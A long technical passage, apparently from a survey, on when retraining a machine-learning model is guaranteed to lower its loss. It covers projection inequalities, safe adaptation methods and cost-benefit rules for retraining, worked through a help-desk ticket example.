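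The guarantee also depends on the set of plausible shares being convex. Suppose the only possible shares are 0 and 0.40, perhaps because a faulty product has either been withdrawn or not. The nearest to the current model's prediction of 0.10 is 0. But if the share is really 0.40, predicting 0 has an expected loss of 0.40, which is 0.07 worse than the current model's 0.33. No fixed prediction has a positive guaranteed gain, because any prediction below 0.10 does worse than the current model if the share is 0.40, and any prediction above 0.10 does worse if the share is 0. A desk that found out which share was true would still gain at least 0.01, so without convexity, exact knowledge can guarantee more than any fixed replacement.

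The inequality can also hold for some non-convex sets. Grünwald and Dawid give the example of a set shaped like the surface of a sphere, where the inequality holds if the current prediction is outside the sphere and fails if it is inside. If the only possible shares were 0.20 and 0.80, changing the prediction from 0.10 to 0.20 would gain at least 0.01 under both.

The divergence must also match the loss. Suppose a forecast says that 80% of tickets need no specialist, 18% need a hardware specialist and 2% need a software specialist, but the desk learns that at least 90% need none. The squared-error projection is 90%, 10% and 0%. Switching to it lowers the expected Brier loss, but makes the log loss infinite if any ticket needs a software specialist. The KL projection, 90%, 9% and 1%, lowers the expected log loss by at least 0.037. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) notes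 that the other members of the Rényi family, which includes KL, don't satisfy the ordinary Pythagorean inequality on convex sets.

With 0-1 loss, predictions of 0.10 and 0.20 both become "no", so accuracy doesn't improve. The general inequality still holds, but it guarantees a gain of zero because "no" is already the best answer at a share of 0.20. If a desk instead assigned a loss of 0.85 to a missed call to a specialist and 0.15 to an unnecessary one, it would call whenever the probability was above 0.15. Moving from 0.10 to 0.20 would then change every answer to "yes" and lower the expected loss by at least 0.05.

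If the current prediction already belongs to U, it is its own projection and the guarantee is zero. This would happen if the share could be anything from 0.05 to 0.40. No other model could guarantee a positive gain either, because the current one might be exactly right. Retraining might still help a great deal, but the desk couldn't prove this in advance.

The guarantee also assumes that replacing the model doesn't change the data. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies people who adjust their features to get a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who temporarily inflate their reported income. A new scoring rule could change what these applicants report, and the old and new models would then be applied to different distributions.

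### Predictions that depend on inputs

A model that reads the ticket text gives each ticket x its own probability f(x). If the distribution of inputs is fixed, the model's excess Brier loss is the average of [p(x) − f(x)]², where p(x) is the true probability. This is again a squared distance, so the same proof works for functions instead of lists of probabilities, provided the possible functions p form a closed convex set.

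Researchers have used this result to explain how a strong model can outperform a weaker model that supplied its training labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) restates a theorem by Charikar and colleagues for squared error. If the functions the strong model can learn form a convex set that contains the truth, its best fit to the weak model's labels is a projection onto that set. The strong model's squared error is then lower than the weak model's by at least the average squared difference between their predictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the inequality to log loss and other Bregman divergences, a class that includes squared distance and KL divergence.

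Convexity is a strong assumption for neural networks, because often no single network of the same size can produce the average of two networks' predictions. *Relating Misfit to Gain* suggests fitting a combination of k models instead, and proves that the possible shortfall in the inequality shrinks as k grows.

*Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) applies a similar idea to several labelled sources and an unlabelled target population. Its method finds the model that explains the most variance in the worst case, over all mixtures of the sources' relations between input and outcome. For outcomes centred on zero, explained variance is the gain over always predicting zero, so the method solves the game on relative loss with zero as the current model's constant prediction. The solution is a weighted average of the source models. If two sources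 imply exactly opposite effects, the average can be zero for every input, which leaves no guaranteed gain. According to the paper, using the full set of mixtures can make predictions too conservative, and prior information about the mixture can improve accuracy.

The guarantee may not hold if the mix of inputs can change as well. Suppose a model predicts 0.15 for hardware tickets and 0.05 for account tickets, each type makes up half of the total, and the desk knows only that the overall share of tickets that need a specialist is between 0.20 and 0.40. The projection adds 0.10 to both predictions and guarantees a gain of 0.01. But if every ticket is about hardware and 20% of them need a specialist, changing the hardware prediction from 0.15 to 0.25 gains nothing.

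Separate ranges for each kind of ticket avoid this problem. Suppose the current model predicts 0.10 for every ticket, and the share is between 0.20 and 0.40 for hardware and between 0.05 and 0.15 for accounts. The desk changes the hardware prediction to 0.20 and keeps the accounts prediction at 0.10. The gain is then at least 0.01 times the proportion of hardware tickets, so it can't be negative.

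In *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023) show that certain Pythagorean relations hold exactly when a predictor passes a set of tests for systematic error. The result applies to a family of losses that includes those of linear and logistic regression. Some practical methods for improving a model are based on such tests.

### Subtracting estimation error

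A desk can't learn a share exactly from a finite sample. If it labels n independent tickets from the current distribution and predicts the sample share, the prediction has an average squared error of θ(1 − θ)/n. The average gain is therefore

(θ − 0.10)² − θ(1 − θ)/n

With 100 labels, the smallest value over the desk's range is 0.01 − 0.0016 = 0.0084, which occurs at a share of 0.20. With only 16 labels, no gain is guaranteed.

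This is an average over possible samples. When the true share is 0.20, the sample share is off by more than 0.10 in about 1% of samples of 100 tickets, and the new prediction is then worse than the old one.

The desk can reduce the error by moving any estimate outside its range to the nearest end of the range. By the projection inequality, this never moves the estimate farther from the true share if the true share is inside the range. At a share of 0.20, this adjustment removes about half of the average squared error and raises the guarantee to about 0.0092.

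That is still below the 0.01 from predicting 0.20, which requires no more labels, so a desk that cared only about the guarantee would stop labeling. But predicting the sample share from 100 tickets gives a higher average gain than predicting 0.20 whenever the true share is above about 0.24. At a true share of 0.40, the average gain is 0.088 instead of 0.05.

Larger models have the same kind of error, but it is harder to calculate. *Relating Misfit to Gain* proves that a model sufficiently close to the exact projection satisfies the inequality with a small error. Training data that differ from deployment data add another error. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, study classifiers trained with artificial examples of a rare class and evaluated on balanced classes. They bound the excess loss, up to constant factors, by the error expected from training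 on truly balanced data plus a term that depends on the total variation distance between the artificial examples and the real rare class.

For SMOTE, a method that creates new examples by altering existing ones, the bound includes an extra term of N^(−1/d), where N is the number of real rare examples and d is the number of input variables. With 1,000 examples, this term is 0.10 for three variables and 0.50 for ten, ignoring constant factors. The actual error may be much smaller, but a bound this large couldn't confirm a guaranteed gain of 0.01.

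### A ceiling on the gain

It is also possible to limit the gain from above. Let the loss lie between 0 and 1, let P_old be the distribution for which the current model is optimal, and let TV be the total variation distance between P_old and the true distribution P. Moving from one distribution to the other changes any model's expected loss by at most TV. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) describes this as the simplest bound in domain adaptation and credits it to Ben-David and colleagues. Applying it to both models gives

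R(P, f₀) ≤ R(P_old, f₀) + TV

R(P, f₁) ≥ R(P_old, f₁) − TV

Since f₀ is optimal for P_old, R(P_old, f₀) is no higher than R(P_old, f₁). Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gain ≤ 2TV

This holds for every possible replacement, so the current model's excess loss is also at most 2TV. If the current model wasn't quite optimal for the old distribution, the analyst must add its excess loss on that distribution to the bound.

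The ceiling is very loose for the tickets. The share has moved from 0.10 to somewhere between 0.20 and 0.40, so TV is between 0.10 and 0.30 and the ceiling, which is twice TV, is between 0.2 and 0.6. The true excess Brier loss for this model is the square of TV, so it is between 0.01 and 0.09. When the shift is small, the square of TV is much smaller than twice TV.

For a share of 0.40, the ceiling of 0.6 exceeds the exact gain of 0.09 for two reasons. First, the ceiling allows the difference between the two models' losses to range from −1 to 1. If the new prediction is 0.40, the difference is 0.45 on specialist tickets and −0.15 on others, a range of only 0.60, which lowers the ceiling to 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18. Second, the derivation ignores how much worse the new prediction would have been on the old tickets, which is 0.09. Subtracting this from 0.18 leaves the exact gain.

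For 0-1 loss, the excess can reach the ceiling. If half the old tickets needed a specialist, always answering "no" was as good as any other constant answer. If the share rises to 0.80, always answering "no" is wrong 80% of the time, and always answering "yes" is wrong 20% of the time. The excess of 0.60 is exactly twice the total variation distance of 0.30. A lower general ceiling therefore requires more information about the loss or the models. Log loss has no such ceiling because it is unbounded.

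TV is hard to estimate. The ceiling requires an upper limit on TV, but a change in one model's error gives only a lower limit. In one of Lv and colleagues' simulations of people adjusting their features, a classifier trained to expect perfectly rational behaviour was 78.5% accurate when people behaved that way and 72.4% accurate when they didn't. Apart from sampling error, the TV between the two distributions must be at least 0.061. *On the Theoretical Equivalence* notes that finite samples can't estimate TV efficiently, because it covers too many possible events. For example, two batches of tickets with no wording in common have a sample TV of 1, and therefore a useless ceiling of 2, even if they come from the same distribution.

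Even when TV is known exactly, the ceiling can greatly overstate what retraining could achieve. For example, under pure covariate shift, a model that already gives the right probability for every input has no excess loss, but the ceiling is positive whenever the mix of inputs changes.

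## Methods that change a model only when improvement is guaranteed

Many methods adapt a classifier to new, unlabelled data by relying on some assumption about how the data changed. Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, conclude that every such classifier fails on some problem. A more cautious approach is to change the model only when doing so lowers the loss under every possibility consistent with the known facts. The methods below take this approach, using different kinds of facts.

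### Matching a known class distribution

Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier of disease subtypes that was built in another country. The hospital's records show how common each subtype is but lack the measurements the classifier uses as inputs, so the hospital can't train a new classifier on them. *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) gives this example and shows how to correct the old classifier's predictions using only the subtype frequencies, whatever type of shift has occurred.

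For a yes-or-no outcome, let p̄ be the average prediction over the new cases and π the true share of positive cases among them. Additive adjustment adds c = π − p̄ to every prediction. On a single case, this changes the Brier loss by

(p + c − y)² − (p − y)² = c² + 2c(p − y)

Averaged over all the cases, p − y equals −c, so the average loss changes by c² − 2c² = −c², whichever cases turn out to be positive. If a ticket model's predictions average 0.10 and 30% of the tickets need a specialist, adding 0.20 to every prediction lowers the average loss by 0.04.

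Multiplicative adjustment instead multiplies the odds of every prediction by the same number w, chosen so that the new predictions average π. This lowers the log loss on a single case by y ln w − ln(1 − p + wp). Only the first term involves the label, so the average reduction depends on the labels only through the share that are positive. That average equals the average KL divergence of the new predictions from the old ones, which can't be negative. Heiser and colleagues credit both guarantees to a 2015 paper by Kull and Flach.

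Using the wrong adjustment for a loss can make the predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts 0.001 for half of all tickets and 0.50 for the other half, and the overall share is 0.30. Additive adjustment changes them to about 0.051 and 0.550, while multiplicative adjustment of the odds changes them to about 0.0015 and 0.599. The table shows how the average loss changes in two situations that both fit the overall share.

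| True shares in the two halves | Brier loss, additive | Brier loss, multiplicative | Log loss, additive | Log loss, multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 60% | −0.002 | −0.005 | +0.018 | −0.010 |
| 10% and 50% | −0.002 | +0.005 | −0.171 | −0.010 |

The matching adjustment lowers the loss by the same amount in both situations. A mismatched adjustment sometimes does much better, but nobody can tell when from the overall share.

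Additive adjustment can also produce impossible predictions, such as −0.04 when it subtracts 0.05 from 0.01. Heiser and colleagues avoid this by finding the closest set of predictions that has the right averages and stays between 0 and 1. The true labels also meet both conditions, so the projection inequality applies. The guaranteed gain is at least as large as before, and an ordinary convex optimization program can find the new predictions.

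These guarantees require the exact class shares. If the estimated share is wrong by e, additive adjustment lowers the average Brier loss by

(π − p̄)² − e²

so it helps only if the estimate is closer to the true share than the model's average prediction is. With a true share of 0.30 and an estimate of 0.38, a model whose predictions average 0.10 still gains about 0.034. A model that averages 0.28 loses 0.006.

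Heiser and colleagues tested inexact class shares on 590 sets of predictions from public classification tasks. They ran 17,527 tests, simulating four kinds of shift and supplying class shares that were either exact or off by 0.01 to 0.08. The bounded adjustment never raised the loss it was designed for when the shares were exact, as the theorem guarantees, but it sometimes did when they were inexact. On average, though, it reduced Brier loss more than the standard correction for label shift did in all 15 combinations of shift size and estimation error, and it reduced log loss more in 13 of the 15. The comparison favoured the new method because only one of the four kinds of shift was a pure label shift, which is what the standard correction is designed for.

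### Keeping the old classifier unless every labelling favours a new one

Kouw and Loog (2017), in *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation*, don't require the class shares. They start with the old classifier f₀ and m new inputs without labels, and choose the classifier f that solves

min over f of max over q of (1/m) Σ [ℓ(f(x_j), q_j) − ℓ(f₀(x_j), q_j)]

Here q is a possible labelling of the inputs, and each label may be a probability. The algorithm alternates between refitting f to the current labelling and changing the labelling in favour of f₀. Keeping the old classifier makes the difference zero for every labelling, so the largest difference for the solution is at most zero. The true labelling is one of the possibilities, so the new classifier's loss on these inputs is no higher than the old one's.

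Some classifiers can be improved without any labels for the new inputs. For example, a linear classifier trained with squared error can predict 1.4 for a label that must be 0 or 1. Changing that prediction to 1 lowers the squared error by 0.16 if the label is 1 and by 0.96 if it is 0. More generally, the method improves a linear classifier exactly when the old one is not the best fit to any possible labelling of the new inputs. If it is the best fit to some labelling, that labelling might be the true one, so any change could make the classifier worse.

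Discriminant analysis leaves more room for improvement because it models the inputs as well as the labels. It fits a normal distribution to the inputs of each class, and its loss is the negative log-likelihood of inputs and labels together. In the best fit, the average of the class means, weighted by the class shares, equals the overall mean of the inputs, which is known without any labels. If the old model's patients had a mean age of 48 and the new patients have a mean age of 55, the old model can't be the best fit, however many of the new patients are ill. Kouw and Loog prove that, with probability one, the loss on the new inputs strictly falls if the inputs are continuous and every class has more distinct cases than there are input variables.

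A model that describes patients' ages better doesn't necessarily diagnose them better, though. Kouw and Loog tested the method on heart-disease data from four hospitals, training the old classifier on each hospital's data in turn and adapting it to each of the others. Adapting a discriminant model from Switzerland to California reduced its loss from 494.9 to −54.5, close to the −54.7 of a model trained on the Californian labels. Yet its area under the ROC curve, the probability of ranking a random ill patient above a random healthy one, was only 0.546, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

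The least-squares version changed the old classifier far less. In most of the 12 hospital pairings, its loss matched the old classifier's to three decimals. When moving from Ohio to Switzerland, for example, the loss stayed at 1.449, although training on Swiss labels gave 0.213. Its average area under the curve was still 0.730, compared with 0.514 to 0.578 for four other adaptive methods. Because its changes were so small, this lead probably came less from its own gains than from the harm the other methods did when their assumptions failed.

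It made a large change when the old predictions were very poor. On the Ionosphere dataset, with 34 input variables and only 50 training cases, the squared error fell from 17.06 to 0.815. An error as high as 17 means that some of the old predictions were outside the range of the labels.

The guarantee covers only the training loss, so the error rate can still rise. It also covers only the inputs used to fit the new classifier, a limit that *Target Contrastive Pessimistic Discriminant Analysis* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) states more explicitly. A classifier fitted to this week's tickets could have a higher loss than the old one on next week's, especially if this week had few tickets.

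### Improving on a baseline in sequential decisions

A system that acts repeatedly, such as one that schedules repairs, affects the situations it will face later. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) applies the same reasoning to policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each state. The analyst starts with a baseline policy, an inaccurate model of how actions change the state, and known limits on the model's errors. The goal is to find the policy with the largest gain over the baseline that is guaranteed for any errors within those limits. The new policy can change the baseline's actions in states where the model is accurate and keep them elsewhere.

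The comparison must evaluate both policies under the same dynamics. Suppose the baseline earns between 4 and 10, depending on how fast machines wear out, and a new policy earns 1 more at every wear rate. Subtracting the baseline's best result from the new policy's worst gives 5 − 10 = −5, which would lead to rejecting a guaranteed improvement.

Petrik and colleagues show that finding the best policy in this sense is NP-hard. They propose an approximate algorithm that did significantly better than standard methods on several test problems. The method's safety depends on the error limits, which are hardest to establish for actions the baseline rarely takes, because past data contain few examples of their effects.

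### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, GPT-4 trained on labels from the much smaller GPT-2 outperformed GPT-2 on the true labels, but did worse than when it was trained on the true labels. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a weak model predicts 0.30 for tickets that say "won't start" and 0.10 for equally common tickets that say "fails to boot". A stronger model represents the two phrases identically, so it must give both the same probability. When trained on the weak model's predictions with squared error, it predicts 0.20 for both, and the average squared difference between the two models' predictions is 0.01. If the true share is the same for both phrases, the strong model's expected loss is exactly 0.01 lower than the weak model's, whatever that share is.

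If the true shares are 0.30 and 0.10, the strong model's loss is 0.01 higher instead. The disagreement is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it whether the strong model is better.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) proves the projection theorem that guarantees a gain of at least the disagreement. The theorem's convexity condition is easy to meet by training only a final linear layer. It is harder to ensure that the set of possible functions contains the true one. If the closest function in the set has a squared error of ε, and the strong model is trained on only n weak labels, the guarantee shrinks by terms proportional to √ε and n^(−1/4). Halving the n^(−1/4) term takes 16 times as many labels.

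The researchers first tested the theorem on 100 artificial tasks, using a weak network with two layers and a strong one with eight. The gain almost exactly equaled the disagreement. When they swapped the two networks' roles, the disagreement instead matched the increase in error. The same reversal happened without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. The larger network then learned a worse representation than the smaller one, so the larger network isn't always the stronger one.

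In another experiment, a 12-layer network was trained to predict physical properties of molecules, separately on the labels from each of eight much smaller networks. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the version for which the weak model's error minus the disagreement is smallest. On the Lipop dataset, that version also had the lowest true error, 1.071. But the difference, which is the predicted ceiling on error before the correction terms, was only 0.897 for that version, and all eight versions had true errors above their predicted ceilings. The difference was therefore useful for choosing a model but didn't bound its error. Calculating it also requires some true labels, to measure the weak model's error.

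The log-loss guarantee in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* requires training the strong model to minimize the KL divergence with its own prediction as the first argument. Ordinary training on weak labels puts the weak model's prediction first, and reversing the order makes the optimization harder. With c classes and a weighted average of k output layers, the gain can fall short of the guarantee by an amount of order √(c/k).

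The experiments used 100 output layers. GPT-2 supplied labels for larger versions of itself on four language tasks, and AlexNet, an older image classifier, supplied them for two stronger classifiers on two image datasets. The larger language models had a lower test loss than GPT-2 on all four tasks, but in both the language and image tests the gain was consistently smaller than the disagreement. The paper attributes much of this shortfall to the larger models' inability to represent the truth, since they had substantial losses even when trained on the true labels. The gains matched the disagreements more closely when the researchers measured loss against the best strong model's predictions instead. This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't restore the guarantee for the real labels, because the substitution makes the premise true by construction.

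### Making a language model's answers consistent

A model can also improve by removing inconsistencies in its own answers. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2025) defines a language model as coherent if it gives the same distribution of answers to a prompt x and to an equivalent prompt x′, such as a paraphrase. The method replaces the current model with its projection onto the set of coherent models. If the ideal model is coherent, the gain is at least the divergence between the new model and the old one.

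For Brier loss, this means averaging the two predictions, weighted by how often each prompt occurs. If x accounts for a fraction λ of the pair's occurrences, the guaranteed gain on that pair is

λ(1 − λ)[f(x) − f(x′)]²

For predictions of 0.30 and 0.10 on equally common prompts, the gain is again 0.01. If one of the prompts makes up only 1% of occurrences, the gain is about 0.0004, so correcting inconsistencies on rarely used wordings helps little. For log loss, the method averages the log odds. With equally common prompts, the new prediction is about 0.18, which lowers the expected log loss by 0.034, whatever the shared true probability is.

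The guarantee fails if a supposed paraphrase changes the correct answer. It also does not cover mistakes the model makes consistently. For example, a model that predicts 0.10 for both prompts when the true value is 0.30 is already coherent, so the method leaves it unchanged.

Mohri and colleagues extend their results to finite samples, softer consistency requirements and cases where the ideal model is only nearly coherent. They also show that a developer who is unsure which loss matters can't generally guarantee improvement by minimizing the worst divergence over a family of losses. The work is theoretical and assumes a convex family of models, so training a neural network would generally only approximate the projection. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies the projection to final answers but still requires the ideal model to be coherent.

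*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, by Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), uses "coherence" in another sense, for behaviour that is easy to compress and predict jointly across contexts. They prove that one form of coherence optimizes a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Optimizing this bound doesn't guarantee improvement, because the original model's accuracy may already exceed it.

### What each method needs

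| Method | What it must know | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Class-distribution adjustment | Share of each class among the new cases | Only the predictions, with no retraining |
| Target contrastive pessimistic risk | Old classifier and unlabelled new inputs | The classifier, refitted without new labels or the old training data |
| Safe policy improvement | Baseline policy and limits on the errors of a model of the dynamics | The policy, in states where a gain is certain |
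| Weak-to-strong training | Weak labels and a convex set of functions that contains the truth | A final layer is enough, if the strong model already exists |
| Coherence projection | Which inputs must have the same true answer | The model, usually through further training |

Most of these methods would not help the ticket desk. Its constant prediction of 0.10 is the best fit to any labelling in which a tenth of the tickets need a specialist, so the contrastive method would keep it. Methods that use paraphrases would also leave it unchanged, because it is the same for every paraphrase. A stronger model trained on labels that are all 0.10 would learn to predict 0.10. Only class-distribution adjustment could help, and it requires an estimate of the current share of tickets that need a specialist, which the desk has to get by labelling tickets.

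## When the gain justifies the cost of retraining once

Retraining a model once pays for itself if

number of predictions × value of a unit of loss × gain > retraining cost

The number of predictions includes only those the retrained model will make before another model replaces it. The cost excludes money already spent, because neither retraining nor keeping the current model can recover it.

Suppose the ticket desk expects a million tickets in that period and loses £1 for each unit of Brier loss, and that the retrained model predicts the true share θ exactly. The gain per ticket is then (θ − 0.10)², so the total gain is £10,000 if the share is 0.20 and £90,000 if it is 0.40. If retraining costs £20,000, the desk needs two million tickets to break even at a share of 0.20, but only about 222,000 at a share of 0.40.

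A new model may also cost more to run. In *The Challenger*, Digalakis, Pérignon and colleagues (2025) study a firm that could switch to a model using newly available data. They subtract the running cost of each prediction from the gain before comparing the total with the cost of switching. If each prediction from the retrained ticket model cost an extra penny, the total gain would fall by £10,000, leaving no gain at a share of 0.20.

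### Putting numbers into the condition

The number of predictions is often the easiest term to forecast, but the gain may not last for all of them. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) studies classifiers that update themselves as data arrive. In one of its comparisons, keeping an update raised accuracy by 0.23 points on the current batch of data and lowered it by 0.20 points on the next. A team therefore can't safely multiply a gain measured today by the number of predictions it expects in a year. If the gain is likely to fade, the left side of the condition should be the sum of the expected gains in each period.

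The value of reducing the loss by one unit depends on how people use the predictions. Suppose the desk calls in a specialist whenever the predicted probability is above a threshold c. A needless call costs £2c, and failing to make a needed call costs £2(1 − c). If c varies between tickets and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the outcome, the average cost per ticket in pounds equals the Brier loss. But if c is always 0.50, changing a prediction from 0.10 to 0.40 doesn't change the decision, so it saves no money.

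The earlier bounds put an upper limit on the gain before anyone trains a new model. After retraining, the team can measure the gain on current data, and Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, shows how to do this with few labels. Two models have the same loss wherever they make the same prediction, so only the cases where they disagree need labels. In Balachandran's tests, audits that needed labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for labelling cases at random.

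The rate at which the two models disagree also limits the gain, and it can be measured without labels. If two yes-or-no models disagree on 1% of a million tickets and an error costs £2, switching can't gain more than £20,000. This limit wouldn't help the ticket desk, because changing 0.10 to any other number changes the prediction for every ticket. By this stage the training has already been paid for, so the gain only has to cover the remaining costs, such as deployment.

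Published retraining costs vary widely. In the table below, the figure for a business forecasting model is the illustrative total from Katz, and the figure for electricity demand is an assumption from *Some models are useful, but when?* (Hoffman, Salerno and colleagues, 2025). The language-model figures are rough estimates from *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025). They cover computing at $10,000 a year per processor and leave out operating costs, which could add 50% to 100%. The last column gives the number of predictions needed to recover the cost if retraining makes each one worth a cent more.

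| Model | Cost | Predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Business forecasting model | $1,000 | 100,000 |
| Small neural network for electricity demand | $4,000 | 400,000 |
| Small academic language model | $2,700 | 270,000 |
| Two intermediate language models | $50,000 and $2 million | 5 million and 200 million |
| Leading language model of 2025 | $20 million to $100 million | 2 billion to 10 billion |

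The most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of estimates up to July 2026. Many leading models cost less. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The research organization Epoch AI converts operations into money using a processor's peak speed, the fraction of that speed achieved, and the hourly price. If we assume 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million. Fine-tuning an existing model can cost far less.

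Developers also spend heavily on experiments before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs for released models. A company that retrains on newer data can avoid much of the experimental cost unless it needs a new training recipe.

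Computing is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing leading models. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues that paying people for the work that went into the training data would cost far more than hardware, energy and engineering. Developers don't pay most of that cost today, but a team that has to commission new examples or labels will pay some of it.

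### Three zones

The desk doesn't know the gain, but it knows the range. If retraining costs less than £10,000, it lowers the desk's total cost at every plausible share. If it costs more than £90,000, keeping the current model is cheaper at every plausible share. The same holds for any ambiguity set:

- Retrain if the cost is below the guaranteed gain.
- Keep the current model if the cost is above the largest possible gain.
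- Otherwise, use a further criterion or collect more information.

The gains here are total amounts of money. The first two conclusions don't depend on which distributions are more likely or on anyone's attitude to risk, because in each case one option is better under every distribution in the set.

Between the two limits, the better choice depends on the true share. Retraining at a cost of C pays only if the share is above

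0.10 + √(C/1,000,000)

which is 0.30 for a cost of £40,000. A looser bound on the gain widens this middle zone. For example, the general ceiling of twice the total variation distance would allow a gain of up to £600,000, so the desk could rule out retraining only if it cost more than that.

### Four limits on what to spend

Decision rules disagree about the middle zone. A desk that insists on a guaranteed gain would pay at most £10,000. If it instead considered all shares from 0.20 to 0.40 equally likely, it would pay up to the average gain:

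£1,000,000 × (0.30³ − 0.10³)/(3 × 0.20) ≈ £43,300

Minimax regret judges each choice by how much worse it does than the better choice at the true share. The regret from retraining is its cost minus £10,000 if the share is 0.20, and the regret from keeping the model is £90,000 minus that cost if the share is 0.40. These regrets are equal when retraining costs £50,000, so retraining is the minimax-regret choice if it costs less than that.

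The remaining rule adds the cost of retraining to the loss, as Wald's definition of risk adds the cost of observations, and compares the worst-case totals. The total is at most £330,000 with the current model and at most £240,000 plus the cost of retraining with a retrained one. The rule therefore favours retraining if it costs less than £90,000.

This rule justifies the highest spending on retraining, even though people usually think of worst-case rules as cautious. Both totals are highest at a share of 0.40, where retraining also gains the most, so the shares at which it gains little don't affect the decision. If retraining cost £80,000, the rule would favour it because it would lower the highest possible total from £330,000 to £320,000. If the share then turned out to be 0.20, the desk would have spent £80,000 to gain £10,000.

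The rule doesn't always favour retraining. If the current model predicted 0.50 instead of 0.10, its loss would be £250,000 at every share. The gain from retraining would then be largest at a share of 0.20 and smallest at 0.40.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost, current prediction 0.10 | Highest acceptable cost, current prediction 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed gain | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Average gain, all shares equally likely | £43,300 | £43,300 |
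| Minimax regret | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Worst-case total cost | £90,000 | £10,000 |

The possible gains range from £10,000 to £90,000 in both columns, but the limit set by the worst-case rule falls from £90,000 to £10,000. The rule is therefore a poor test of whether retraining is good value, but it does suit an organization that must keep its total below a fixed amount. If the desk would have to close at £325,000, spending £80,000 to cap the total at £320,000 would make sense.

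### Using the probability of a shift

Some teams would rather estimate the probability that the data have changed. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz recommends retraining when

probability of a shift > churn cost / bias cost

Churn cost is the cost of retraining when nothing has changed. Bias cost is the loss from keeping an outdated model after a shift. The rule follows from the break-even condition if retraining always costs the same, removes the whole loss after a shift, and gains nothing when there has been no shift.

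In Katz's example, the churn cost is about $1,000 and the bias cost is $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. Over ten days outdated, the bias cost would be $5,000, so the team should retrain if the probability of a shift exceeds 20%.

In *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt*, Katz instead divides the churn cost by the sum of the churn and waiting costs. The two formulas agree if the waiting cost is defined as how much more it costs to wait than to retrain after a shift. That difference is $4,000 in the ten-day case, so the threshold is still 20%. A team that used the full $5,000 as the waiting cost in Katz's formula would get a threshold of about 17% and retrain too readily.

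The rule doesn't account for how serious each shift is. If retraining the ticket model costs £20,000, a 23% chance that the share has risen to 0.40 is enough to justify it, but a rise to 0.20 isn't, even if it is certain. Katz's more general version accounts for this by comparing the cost with the expected excess loss. If all shares from 0.20 to 0.40 are equally likely, it gives the desk the same limit of £43,300.

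Both versions require a probability that we may not be able to estimate from the data. A drift alarm usually indicates that recent data would be surprising if nothing had changed, but it doesn't give the probability of a change. Katz suggests giving shifts a higher prior probability around events such as product launches and price changes. This is sensible, but two reasonable people could still choose very different priors.

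### Learning the share before deciding

The desk could also label more tickets before committing itself. Suppose retraining costs £40,000, all of it for validation and deployment, so learning the share first wouldn't reduce the bill. If all shares from 0.20 to 0.40 are equally likely, retraining immediately has an average net gain of £3,300. A desk that learned the share first would retrain only if it was above 0.30, and its average net gain would be

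£1,000,000 × [(0.30³ − 0.20³)/3 − 0.04 × 0.10]/0.20 ≈ £11,700

Learning the share is therefore worth about £8,300. Statisticians call this the expected value of perfect information.

Under minimax regret, the same information is worth up to £30,000, because retraining immediately could waste that much. Under the guaranteed-gain rule it is worth nothing, because the desk would keep its model without the information, and the share might turn out to be too low for retraining to pay for itself. It is also worth nothing under the worst-case total cost rule, because the desk would still retrain at a share of 0.40, where the total cost is highest.

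*Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies this calculation to the choice between using a heart-attack risk model and treating everyone. Current evidence narrowly favoured the model. Across all heart attacks in the US, the expected harm from not knowing the better choice was equivalent to missing 400 true cases a year or treating 19,600 people unnecessarily. These figures are equivalent because the study used a risk threshold of 2%, which makes one true case worth 49 unnecessary treatments.

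Real samples give imperfect information. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the value of a validation study of a given size before it is run. For the ticket desk, a normal approximation gives about £7,300 for 200 new labels and £8,200 for 2,000. The first 200 labels are worth about £36 each, and the next 1,800 only about 50p each. If a label costs £2, the desk should buy a few hundred but not 2,000.

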